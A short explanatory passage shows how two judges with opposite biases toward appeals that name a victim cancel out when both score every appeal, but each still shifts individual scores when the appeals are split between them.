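Even when the biases cancel, how a charity uses the panel matters. Suppose one judge adds 0.6 points for a name and another subtracts 0.6. If both score every appeal and the charity averages their scores, a name makes no difference. If the charity divides the appeals between them to save money, the average effect across all appeals is still zero, but each appeal with a named victim gains or loses 0.6 points depending on which judge scores it.
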